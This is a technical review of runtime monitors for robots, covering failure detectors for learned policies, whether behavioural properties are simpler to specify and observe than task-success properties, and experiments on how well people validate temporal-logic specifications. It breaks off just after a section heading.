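| Simulated box closing, task-progress failures | 65% (3%) | 88% (11%) | 96% (14%) |
| Simulated covering of a box, task-progress failures | 12% (7%) | 85% (7%) | 88% (11%) |
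| Real robot pushing a chair | 80% (10%) | 90% (0%) | 100% (10%) |

Across the two simulated tests with task-progress failures, the consistency check caught 44% of the failures and the two checks together caught 93%. Combining the checks raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The 44% figure combines two very different rates. In the covering task, the policy often moved smoothly but laid a blanket in the wrong place, and the consistency check missed almost all of these failures.

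The VLM check depended heavily on the choice of model. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box-closing task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the blanket-covering task. With the models swapped, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful covering runs, and Claude did so in 69% of successful box-closing runs. Sentinel is meant to need no failure data, but a factory with a new task would still need its own successful test runs to choose a model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the leading models of 2024, and the team expected later ones to do better.

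### The 20 real runs

In the real-world test, a mobile robot had to push a chair under a table. The team recorded 10 successful and 10 failed runs, so the percentages in the last row of the table correspond to 8, 9 and 10 failures caught. The consistency check raised one false alarm and the VLM none. Ten failed runs are too few to show that the combination catches every failure, because a monitor with a true positive rate of 75% would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

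In the failed runs, the consistency check raised its alarm after 9.8 seconds on average, the VLM after 12.9 seconds and the combination after 9.6 seconds. The team ran all the detectors on recordings, and GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer a video request. The reported times seem to leave out this wait, because GPT-4o's alarm in one simulated test is timed at only 5.6 seconds. With the wait included, the VLM's alarm in the chair task would reach a supervisor about 27 seconds into the run. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is just not making progress rarely needs urgent help. They rely on the faster consistency check for movements that might knock something over.

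Speed matters less if the alarm comes at the end of the run anyway. In the covering task, Claude's alarms came after 12.0 seconds on average, the latest time the team reported for that task. A time-out might have raised the alarm just as early, if another sensor could tell whether the robot had covered the box.

The tests also score the behavioural check only on how well it predicts task failure. Agia and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot doesn't complete its task in time. If the robot closes the box in time but damages a lid, an alarm counts as false, even though it might be useful to a factory owner.

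### How many good runs does a threshold need?

Sentinel's consistency check needs a threshold, and the team sets it with conformal calibration. This method uses the scores of past successful runs to limit the false alarm rate without assuming how the scores are distributed. Suppose there are M such runs and the false alarm rate should be at most δ. The appendix to the Sentinel paper sorts the final scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the score in position

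⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For δ = 5%, this gives

- ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49 for 50 runs, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score;
- ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈10.45⌉ = 11 for 10 runs, but there is no 11th score.

With 10 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%. That guarantee requires at least 19 runs, because 20 × 0.95 = 19.

This is because, if a new successful run is like the M earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1 scores. With 50 earlier runs, the new score exceeds the 49th smallest earlier score only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With 10 earlier runs, it has a 1/11 probability, or 9.1%, of exceeding even the largest earlier score.

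The experiments did not follow the appendix exactly. According to the main text, the team used the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the chair. Under the usual definition, the 95th percentile of 50 scores is the 48th smallest, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 3/51, or 5.9%. For the chair, the 95th percentile of 10 scores is at most the largest score, so the guaranteed limit can't be lower than 9.1%. The one false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with that limit, but ten runs are too few to test it.

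The guarantee covers the whole run, even though the monitor checks the score many times. The score is a sum of statistical distances, which are never negative, so it never falls. A score that exceeds the threshold at any point therefore also exceeds it at the end, and limiting the probability of a high final score limits the probability of a false alarm at any time. For a score that can fall, the developer would have to calibrate on the highest value in each run instead.

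The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies only to new runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It says nothing about successes in unfamiliar conditions, such as those with the resized boxes.
- It says nothing about how many failures the monitor catches. Agia and colleagues note that guaranteeing this would require data from failed runs.
- It holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular set can give a higher rate. With familiar boxes, the different versions of the consistency check had false alarm rates of 5% to 10%.
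- It doesn't cover the VLM. If either check can trigger an alarm, their false alarm rates can add up.

The calibration runs also determine what counts as normal. The team removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, because including them would have made the monitor less sensitive to that behaviour. As a result, the guarantee applies only to successful runs that would have passed the same inspection. The team also tried calibrating on human demonstrations to avoid collecting new runs. This produced many more false alarms, because a policy drifts into situations that the demonstrators never encountered.

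### Signals from inside the policy

More recent work mostly monitors vision-language-action models (VLAs), larger policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot actions. Drawing many samples from a VLA takes time, and Seligmann and colleagues found that the consistency check with 32 samples was too slow for real-time use with two of them, X-VLA and π0.5. They developed a version that needs less computation because it compares only the predictions the policy makes anyway. It divides the disagreement by the speed of the planned movement, because a deviation of one centimetre matters more when the robot is slowly placing a block than when swinging its arm across the table. It also averages over time, so a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm.

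Their second detector measures whether the network's internal activity is unusual. It records the features in the last layer for all the training data and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. During a run, it compares the current features f with these values:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Deviations count for more in features that usually vary little. For example, if two independent features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to d² in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

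The complete monitor, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either detector exceeds its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with both VLAs, using about 80 runs for each policy. They found that the consistency detector works best when a failing robot makes jerky movements, while the feature detector does better when the robot repeats an action endlessly or falls back on standard movements that don't fit the situation.

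They compare the detectors by average precision, which summarises, over all possible thresholds, what share of alarms are correct as the detector catches more and more failures. A perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 12 combinations of task and policy, the results are:

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Cheaper consistency detector | 0.89 |
| VLA-FAIL (either detector) | 0.86 |
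| Feature detector | 0.82 |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 0.63 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The figures only partly support this, since the consistency detector did slightly better on its own. But it did worse than the combination in the drawer task, and the feature detector often raised alarms earlier.

In a large simulated benchmark, Sentinel's check scored almost 1.00 with the X-VLA policy but only 0.45 with π0.5. The high rates in the original paper therefore don't carry over to every learned policy.

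Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, use internal signals for a task check instead. They trained a simple linear formula, or probe, to estimate from π0.5's internal activity what fraction of the task remains. The training data consist only of successful runs, and the labels require no human work. At time t in a run of length T, the remaining fraction is 1 − t/T. During a new run, the monitor calculates

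score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is now the average length of a successful run. Suppose a delivery usually takes 300 seconds. After 150 seconds, half of it should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is +0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds the threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers one. But a robot that has waited for people in the aisle may do so, even if it will still deliver the kit.

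The team compared the probe with other detectors on the same 600 simulated runs. They included SAFE, a 2025 detector that learns from the internal activity in labelled successes and failures, and Robometer, a 2026 model that estimates progress from video. The table gives the share of failures each had caught at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Detector | Input | Halfway through the run | By the end |
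|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | internal activity | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple version | internal activity | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | internal activity | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, as published | video | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | video | 34% | 72% |

Even the best of these missed almost a quarter of the failures. Some runs may not have gone wrong by the halfway point, so the low numbers there are less worrying than they look. The probe did well given that it had no failures to learn from, while SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer had 300. It also takes only 0.026 milliseconds per check, compared with 550 for Robometer.

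The same comparison included Sentinel's consistency check. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sentinel's check scored 0.48 and the probe scored 0.91. A team testing its own method against others may tune the others less carefully, but the result agrees with the low score that Seligmann and colleagues found for the same policy in simulation.

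Detectors of this kind need access to the policy's internal features, which a factory may not have if it buys a closed model. *ActProbe* (2026) raises this objection and also argues that these features mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a detector trained on some tasks may not work on others. *ActProbe* therefore uses only the robot's actions.

Whether the second objection holds depends on how the detector uses the features. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on three others. The progress probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and the score of SAFE's simple version fell from 0.93 to 0.90. But the score of a detector that measures only how unusual the features are fell from 0.90 to 0.63. The policy had trained on all of the tasks, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a task that is new to both the policy and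 the detector.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a detector designed to predict both a failure and its type, chosen from a fixed list, before the failure happens. Knowing the type, which an alarm alone doesn't provide, would help a person or a recovery program choose a response.

Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss consistent but wrong behaviour, such as a policy confidently stopping or ignoring its instruction, if both the policy's features and its actions look normal. If somebody tells the kit-carrying robot to go to station C and it drives smoothly to B, as it has hundreds of times, both detectors may fail to flag the error. The researchers suggest adding a VLM, which can compare what the robot is doing with its instruction.

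### Judging the task from video

*RoboMonitor* presents a monitor of this kind that needs only the written instruction and the camera images, so it works with any controller, even one whose internal signals are inaccessible. At each moment, it estimates the current phase of the task (such as "pick" or "place"), the probability that something has failed and the probability that the task is complete. The paper contrasts this with two other video judges, AHA and Guardian, that must be told which step the robot is working on.

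Training has two stages because robot recordings are plentiful but few are labelled. The developers first used 25 hours of unlabelled recordings to train a model to predict how the scene would look after the robot's next commands. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of runs in which people had marked the phases, failures and completion. They also trained it to give consistent answers over time, since a monitor that keeps switching between "pick" and "place" is little use to a program deciding what to do next. With a standard VLM, this consistency training reduced unwarranted switches from 15% to 5%.

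The developers tested the monitor on 66 new runs of four tasks, after fine-tuning with either 52 or 100 labelled runs. The rivals were Robometer and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM, both fine-tuned with the same labels. All values are percentages, and those for completion and failure are average precision, which is not the share of failures caught:

| Labelled runs | Model | Phase accuracy | Completion | Failure |
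|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | RoboMonitor | 93.1 | 87.6 | 45.9 |
| 52 | Robometer | 88.8 | 85.4 | 59.4 |
| 52 | Qwen3-VL | 86.8 | 74.0 | 46.4 |
| 100 | RoboMonitor | 93.6 | 92.3 | 72.0 |
| 100 | Robometer | 91.7 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| 100 | Qwen3-VL | 91.2 | 84.8 | 61.0 |

With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor was best at recognising phases and completion, but Robometer was much better at detecting failures. Robometer's developers had already trained it on failed runs, which may explain its advantage, while RoboMonitor's first stage had no failure labels. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor was ahead on all three tasks. Its failure-detection score rose by 26 points while its phase accuracy barely changed, so a developer who mainly wants to catch failures has good reason to label more runs. Each model was trained only twice, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

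A general-purpose model without fine-tuning is still not an adequate substitute. Even with labelled examples in its prompt, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, scored only 74.7 for phases, 64.1 for completion and 32.5 for failures.

The developers also connected RoboMonitor to a program that starts a prepared recovery when the monitor reports a failure. They ran 40 trials of a simulated sorting task and 40 of a real task in which two arms pack reels into a tote:

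| | Simulated sorting | Real packing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Trials completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| False alarms that started a recovery | 0 | 0 |

In the real task, the monitor missed three failures, and the robot didn't recover from two that the monitor detected, which together match the five uncompleted trials. The monitor raised no false alarms, which is encouraging but not conclusive. At least 22 of the real trials had no failure, and a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would have about a one in ten chance of raising no alarms in 22 such trials. How much a false alarm matters depends on how many robots a supervisor has to watch.

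RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds per answer, compared with 14 seconds for Sentinel's requests to GPT-4o. Model speed therefore no longer forces designers to pair a quick behavioural check with a slow task check. But RoboMonitor has to learn the phases of each task from labelled runs, while Sentinel's VLM needed only a description. Its developers also mention that RoboMonitor assigns a single phase to the whole robot, so it can't represent two arms working on different steps at once.

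### Failures that hardly show

Some failures are hard to detect from either the policy or the camera images. In one of the six real tasks that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, the robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. A few beans can land on the table even when the robot moves exactly as it did in training, and they take up only a small part of the image. The progress probe scored 0.26 at telling failed moments from successful ones, and the fine-tuned Robometer scored 0.53, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

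The policy's internal activity may contain a sign of the spilled beans that the progress probe failed to use. A detector that measures how unusual the same activity is scored 0.74, and the probe itself scored 0.84 when the team trained it on other tasks. These results cast doubt on the team's suggestion that the activity may not change enough when beans fall. However, each task had only 20 test runs, and the published table seems to contain errors. The published average for the probe is 0.78, but its six listed scores average 0.72. The published average for the detector is 0.69, but its listed scores average 0.76, which would place it above the probe.

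## Which properties are simpler to specify and observe?

"Never spill" takes two words, but two of the detectors in the coffee-bean test did no better than guessing at when a robot had broken that rule. A property can be easy to state and hard to observe. The claim that behavioural properties are simpler than task-success properties could therefore mean at least five things:

- The formula is shorter.
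- The monitor needs fewer signals.
- The monitor has to observe less of the run.
- The monitor needs to know less about the robot's surroundings.
- The property stays the same when the robot gets a new task.

The table compares five properties of the kit-carrying robot on these measures. The speed limit of 1.5 metres per second is invented, and station B now has a barcode reader.

| Property | Formula | Signals | Part of the run needed | Knowledge of surroundings | After a change of task |
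|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 1.5 m/s | one comparison | wheel speed | all of it | none | unchanged |
| At least 2 m from people | one comparison | scanner or cameras, with software that recognises people | all of it | where every nearby person is | unchanged |
| Battery above 20% | one comparison | battery charge | all of it, but with few readings | none | unchanged, unless the 20% is a reserve for this route |
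| Robot at B within 600 s | one comparison, one time limit | position, clock | the arrival | where B is | new station and deadline |
| Correct kit at B within 600 s | one comparison, one time limit | barcode scan, order, clock | the scan | none | new order, and a reader at the new station |

The speed limit is the strongest example of a behavioural property that is simple to specify and observe. It needs one signal and no map, and it still applies when the robot goes to station C instead. The distance rule is just as short and also holds when the destination changes, but it needs the hardest observation in the table. The kit check is a task-success property, and it can be done with a single scan.

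### Length of the formula

All five formulas fit on one line. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the speed limit is

G (speed ≤ 1.5),

and the arrival property is

F[0,600] (distance to B ≤ 0.5).

The gap seems much larger in Schirmer and colleagues' aircraft examples, but the longer specification also does more. Their speed limit takes one line, while "reach every new waypoint within its time limit" takes 20. Those 20 lines calculate the distance to each waypoint from the aircraft's position, start a timer for every waypoint added during the flight, and warn if a timer runs out. The speed limit takes the speed as an input and doesn't have to keep track of anything.

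They also write one behavioural property in three ways, which allows a fairer comparison. The property is that after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three readings within a second. The temporal logic version takes one line because separate code works out whether the altitude has risen. The version in RTLola, a monitoring language that calculates with the measured values directly, takes six lines, and a handwritten program takes 41. The length of a specification therefore depends heavily on the language and on how much computation it leaves to other code.

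The gripper rule that Paltrinieri and Ferrando enforced during a drive also leaves a lot to other code. The formula is

G (request to open gripper ⇒ ¬ navigation active),

but a separate function has to recognise the request among the robot's messages. It also has to work out whether a drive is under way, from the reply that accepted the goal and the status updates that followed. Anyone who counts only the formula misses most of the programming.

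A formula can also be short because it leaves something out. One of Schirmer and colleagues' mission properties requires an aircraft to fly to its destination by way of A and then B. Their formula requires the aircraft to stay away from B until it has reached A, and away from the destination until it has reached B, so an aircraft that visits A and B and then flies home satisfies it without reaching the destination. The same paper has a behavioural rule that an emergency landing site must always be within one kilometre, but the formula for it sets the limit at 200 metres. Specialists wrote both formulas, and each is only one line long, so a short specification isn't necessarily right.

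### Signals

Checking even a speed limit may require more than one signal. Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, monitored a TurtleBot3, a small robot with two driven wheels. They distinguish wheel speed from the robot's actual speed. In mud or sand, the wheels can spin while the robot hardly moves. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a robot sliding down a wet ramp with its wheels locked has a wheel speed of zero. The team therefore estimated the actual speed using SLAM, in which the robot builds a map and locates itself on it. Wheel speed alone is probably enough in a factory with dry, level floors.

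Betzer and colleagues also monitored a rule that the robot's braking distance must never exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. A laser scanner measures the distance to the obstacle directly, and the monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle because the rule is the same for people and pallets. The kit-carrying robot's monitor has to recognise people, because the robot couldn't drive between the racks if it had to stay 2 metres from everything. In the ARIAC competition, the distance monitor needed an extra node even though the simulator already had everyone's position.

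Sensors may need monitors of their own. Dust and noise can corrupt the TurtleBot's scanner readings, so Betzer and colleagues added a property to check them. The robot's computer was too weak to run all the monitors, so they ran them in a digital twin, a software model of the robot on a remote server. The robot sent each planned movement to the twin and carried it out only after the twin approved it. The robot's actual speed was up to 41% closer to its intended speed than with the standard navigation software, but this improvement required a more elaborate system than a monitor that reads one signal.

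The kit check looks easier, since the monitor only has to compare the scanned code with the order. But it needs a reader at every station, and the reader identifies only the label, so the monitor would approve a correctly labelled box containing the wrong parts.

With learned policies, checking behaviour can require more access than checking task success. Sentinel's consistency check needs samples of the policy's planned movements, whereas RoboMonitor, once trained, needs only camera images and a written instruction.

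Every extra message also takes time to monitor. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's benchmark, the median monitoring overhead was 5.45 milliseconds per action when the result was a list of two numbers, and 16.80 milliseconds when it was a list of 20. Longer lists meant larger messages and more progress reports. They suggest using more compact messages and monitoring only the relevant steps. A delivery monitor that doesn't need to warn early could ignore the progress reports and read only the acceptance of the goal and the final result.

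### How much of the run the monitor needs

A rule with "always" in it requires good data throughout the run. Suppose the distance monitor takes 10 readings per second for 600 seconds, and one reading in 10,000 wrongly places a person within 2 metres. If these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false violation in a run is

1 − 0.9999^6000 ≈ 45%.

If the barcode reader misreads one code in 10,000 and the monitor accepts the first scan as final, the monitor gives the wrong verdict on only one delivery in 10,000.

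Gaps in the data also affect some monitors more than others. If the scanner fails for ten seconds, the distance monitor can no longer confirm that the robot kept its distance, because somebody could have walked past during the gap. The arrival monitor can still give the right verdict later if the position estimate fails for ten seconds on the way to B. The speed monitor has the same problem as the distance monitor, though a wheel sensor is usually more reliable than software that recognises people. Battery charge changes so slowly that one reading a minute may be enough.

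An engineer can reduce false violations by smoothing the readings, but some methods need more memory than others. Schirmer and colleagues explain that a monitor can calculate an average over a time window efficiently, because it can summarise parts of the window and combine the summaries. A median is less affected by a single extreme reading, but the monitor has to store every value in the window. An engineer can't know in advance how much memory this will take without knowing how many readings will arrive. At a steady 10 readings per second, a one-second median needs only ten stored values, so the problem is serious mainly for sensors with unpredictable rates. Smoothing can also hide a real but brief violation.

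### Knowledge of the surroundings

The arrival monitor and the distance monitor both rely on positions. Station B is fixed, so an engineer can enter its coordinates once. The distance monitor has to locate people again with every reading because they move, and it must include those who have just stepped out from behind a rack.

A fixed battery threshold requires no such knowledge, but a more useful battery rule might. Schirmer and colleagues give the example that at least two contingency options must still be possible with the current battery consumption. For the kit-carrying robot, these might be two charging stations, and the monitor would need data on how far away they are and whether the aisles leading to them are clear.

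Other behavioural rules in the same paper need even more information. To check that an emergency landing site is always near enough, a monitor needs the aircraft's position and a map of the sites. To check that the average noise within one kilometre of houses stays below 50 decibels, it needs the locations of the houses and the level of noise reaching them. Neither rule involves a goal, but both need far more information about the surroundings than a check of whether the aircraft has reached a waypoint.

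### Reuse when the task changes

The clearest advantage of behavioural properties seems to be that they are simpler to specify and observe. *Rule Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* proposes that developers declare safety rules separately from the robot's main program and state them in terms of what an outside observer can see of the software. The rules can then stay in place when developers rewrite the program for another job.

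However, a rule may become inadequate even though the monitor can still check it. Fisher, Collins and colleagues warn in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a safety analysis is likely to break down completely if people use a system in a way its designer didn't anticipate. Suppose a safety engineer set a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second for a robot that carries closed boxes of screws, and the factory later loads it with open containers of solvent. The monitor will report that the robot is within the limit, even if that speed is fast enough to spill solvent at every corner.

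Task-success properties can also be reused. The 20-line waypoint specification is a template that the monitor fills in whenever somebody adds a waypoint and a time limit. A factory could likewise write "for every order, the right kit reaches the right station before the deadline" once and use it for every delivery, though the monitor would still need the details of each new order.

Schirmer and colleagues point out that if the number of waypoints is unlimited, so are the memory and running time that the template's monitor may need. A robot that accepts one order at a time avoids this problem because its monitor needs only one timer. The advantage of a behavioural property is therefore narrower than reusability. A behavioural property needs no information about the new task, while a task-success property does.

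### Who supplies the specification

Deciding what the monitor should check can take more work than writing the formula. Behavioural rules often come from safety engineers' hazard analyses. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) reports a case study on a mobile platform with an arm, in which the team derived 13 invariants from a hazard analysis that had 100 lines with a severity above zero. Each invariant may be short, but the team had to go through the whole analysis to find them.

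LAAS-CNRS has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. Rules about animals would be of little use at an airport, so behavioural rules that still apply after a change of task may not apply in a different workplace.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues divide the knowledge an autonomous system needs into separate models, three of which suggest who might supply a monitor's properties:

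- The safety model comes from certification, including the safety case and the analysis of possible faults.
- The self model describes how the robot's components should behave. If a sensor should send 20 updates a second and sends only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty.
- The task model covers the robot's tasks, their risks and the schedule.

For the kit-carrying robot, a safety engineer could supply the speed limit and take the distance rule from a standard. The battery's manufacturer could supply a minimum charge. A mission planner knows the station and the deadline, and the worker at station B knows the right kit. That worker may also know requirements nobody has written down, for example that a kit is useless if it arrives upside down.

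The task-success specification may be easier to obtain than the safety rules, because the factory's computers already contain the order. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's system, the monitor also receives the goal in the request that starts each drive. But a monitor that takes its specification from that request can't detect a mistake in the request. Suppose the order is for station B and the planning software sends the robot to C. A monitor that uses the request will report success when the robot reaches C, while one that uses the original order will detect that nothing has arrived at B.

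### Published guidance and field evidence

*Guidelines for Developers and QA Teams* is an online catalogue of advice for ROS developers that accompanies the paper by Caldas and colleagues on runtime verification and field testing. For choosing properties, it recommends identifying timing, security and privacy, and safety constraints. A delivery deadline could count as a timing constraint, but no guideline in this group covers what would count as a successful task. The catalogue then recommends writing the properties in a logic-based or domain-specific language. Its maintainers added FRET as an example in March 2026.

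More of the advice concerns making a robot observable. Several guidelines would help with the kit-carrying robot:

- Each node should have a single responsibility. If one node controls only the gripper, its messages are easier to interpret than those of a node that also moves the arm.
- Time should never run backwards anywhere in the system. Otherwise the robot's arrival could have an earlier timestamp than the order.
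- Developers should provide interfaces for querying the software's internal state and for logging and filtering. A monitor could then find out whether a delivery is active without having to infer it from other messages.
- They should also provide an interface for injecting faults, which lets them test whether a monitor notices a failure.

This advice applies to both kinds of property. The catalogue doesn't rank properties by how hard they are to specify or observe.

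The research literature doesn't seem to have measured whether task properties or behaviour properties are simpler to specify and observe. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, searched for papers from 2007 to 2024 and selected 181 from over 20,000 results. Of these, 130 used model checking and 24 used runtime verification, which became substantially more common after 2013. Temporal logic was the most popular way to state properties, used in 90 papers. The survey doesn't count how many properties concerned the task and how many concerned behaviour, or measure how much work each kind took.

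Other counts don't show which kind of property engineers find easier, because each comes from a search for only one kind. Menghi and colleagues collected mission requirements, and Masson's case study started from hazards. A direct test would have engineers specify both kinds for the same robot while researchers recorded the time they took, the instrumentation they had to add and the mistakes they made. No such study seems to have been published.

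The claim that behavioural properties are simpler is therefore based more on argument and selected examples than on measurement. The examples support it for speed limits and fixed battery thresholds, but not for distance from people. They also suggest that a well-placed barcode reader can make a task-success property easier to check than many behavioural ones.

Azaiez and colleagues suggest that temporal logic may be popular because properties written in it are easier to explain to the people involved in a project. This is their interpretation of their counts, and they did not test it with those people.

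## Can people tell what a formal specification allows?

Azaiez and colleagues suggest that temporal logic is easy to explain, and other researchers have made similar claims. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than its own authors tried to interpret one.

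Somebody has to approve a monitor's rule before the robot starts work. If that person misreads the rule, the robot can do what they thought they had forbidden without the monitor raising an alarm.

The approver also has a harder job than the monitor, which only has to check whether one observed run belongs to L(φ), the set of runs that satisfy the property. Write W for the set of runs that the approver would accept. The approver has to judge whether

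L(φ) ⊆ W,

which means that every run the rule allows is acceptable. One bad run in L(φ) is enough to show that the rule is inadequate, but confirming that it is adequate means considering all of them. Engineers call this validation. (A rule can also forbid acceptable runs, which leads to false alarms.)

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues turned this judgement into a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and an STL specification that constrained the blue robots' movements. They then chose one of three answers:

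- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

An invented example with simpler rules shows why this is hard. Suppose a robot wins if it reaches the flag within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red player. The specification is

G[0,30] (distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,35] (at the flag).

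This specification is invalid because a robot that arrives at step 33 satisfies it but loses. It still looks like a description of winning, and it is easy to think of winning runs that satisfy it.

The 62 participants came mostly from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the team also invited specialists in formal methods. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with the field. After an introduction and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60, and the team paid extra for correct answers. The specifications came in three formats:

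- the STL formula itself;
- a text version, with English words in place of the symbols and each statement on its own line;
- a decision tree.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the text version.

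Participants were more likely to approve an invalid specification than to reject a valid one. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for only one winning plan. A factory manager could make the same mistake by approving a rule after checking only that it fits an ordinary delivery.

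Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). Education was also a significant factor in the main analysis, though not in a separate correlation. Participants with little familiarity were very slightly more confident when they were right. Those with more familiarity were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so an expert's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second review. Siu told MIT News (2023) that even people who work on formal methods have little training in checking specifications this way, and that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system.

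### Drawing example runs first

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples, which teachers call active learning. Their game has the simpler rules used in the invented example above. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, in one of three groups:

- The control group saw only the specification and the map.
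- A second group had to draw runs before answering. To answer "valid", they needed three winning runs that satisfied the specification. To answer "invalid", they needed one losing run that satisfied it.
- A third group had the same task with feedback. A runtime monitor checked each run and rejected it if it violated the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
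|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. The team analysed 43 of the 55 participants, excluding eight who had given up and four who had been thinking aloud. With groups this small, the true effect of drawing runs with feedback could be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

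The runs that people drew suggest why the exercise didn't help more. Without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the specification. Participants who drew runs that satisfied it were more often right about valid specifications, but more often wrong about invalid ones. In the invented example, a participant could meet the requirement for answering "valid" by drawing three runs that reach the flag by step 30. All three would satisfy the specification, but none would show the robot arriving at step 33. Some participants seem to have reached the right answer, "invalid", by drawing a losing run that the specification did not allow.

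### Comparing 45% with 65%

The second experiment's average is 20 percentage points higher, but the two tests were different:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | three | two |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Task in the game | fetch a flag and bring it home | reach a goal within 30 steps |

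The scores can be roughly corrected for guessing by assuming that people either know the answer or guess at random. On that assumption, participants knew the answer in (45 − 33) / (100 − 33) ≈ 18% of cases in 2023 and (65 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 30% in 2024, so the gap shrinks to about 12 points. The assumption is doubtful, because participants in 2023 leaned towards "valid" instead of guessing evenly. They also got no credit for recognising an invalid specification if they chose the wrong reason, and the 2024 average leaves out the people who gave up.

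The standard deviations need care too. They describe the spread between participants, and some of that spread is luck. If everybody had a 65% chance of getting each of ten questions right, their scores would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 10) ≈ 15 percentage points,

which is what the 2024 experiment found. It therefore gives no evidence that some participants were better at the task than others. The same calculation for 30 questions at 45% gives 9 points, well below the 20 points observed in 2023, so in that experiment some people really were better. A company could probably find good reviewers by testing them, as long as the test had more than ten questions.

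### How general is the bias towards approval?

The 2024 experiment did not reproduce the bias. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that approval took more work for two of the three groups, who had to draw three runs to approve a specification but only one to reject it.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) did find the bias, in a test of 86 people who knew Python. An assertion is similar to a monitor: it is a check inside a program that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The participants judged whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what a short function should do. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their average confidence was around 4 out of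 5 in both cases. Experience with programming or with assertions didn't predict accuracy.

Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. A manager who rewards quick approvals may therefore lead people to accept more incorrect assertions.

### A short formula that readers get wrong

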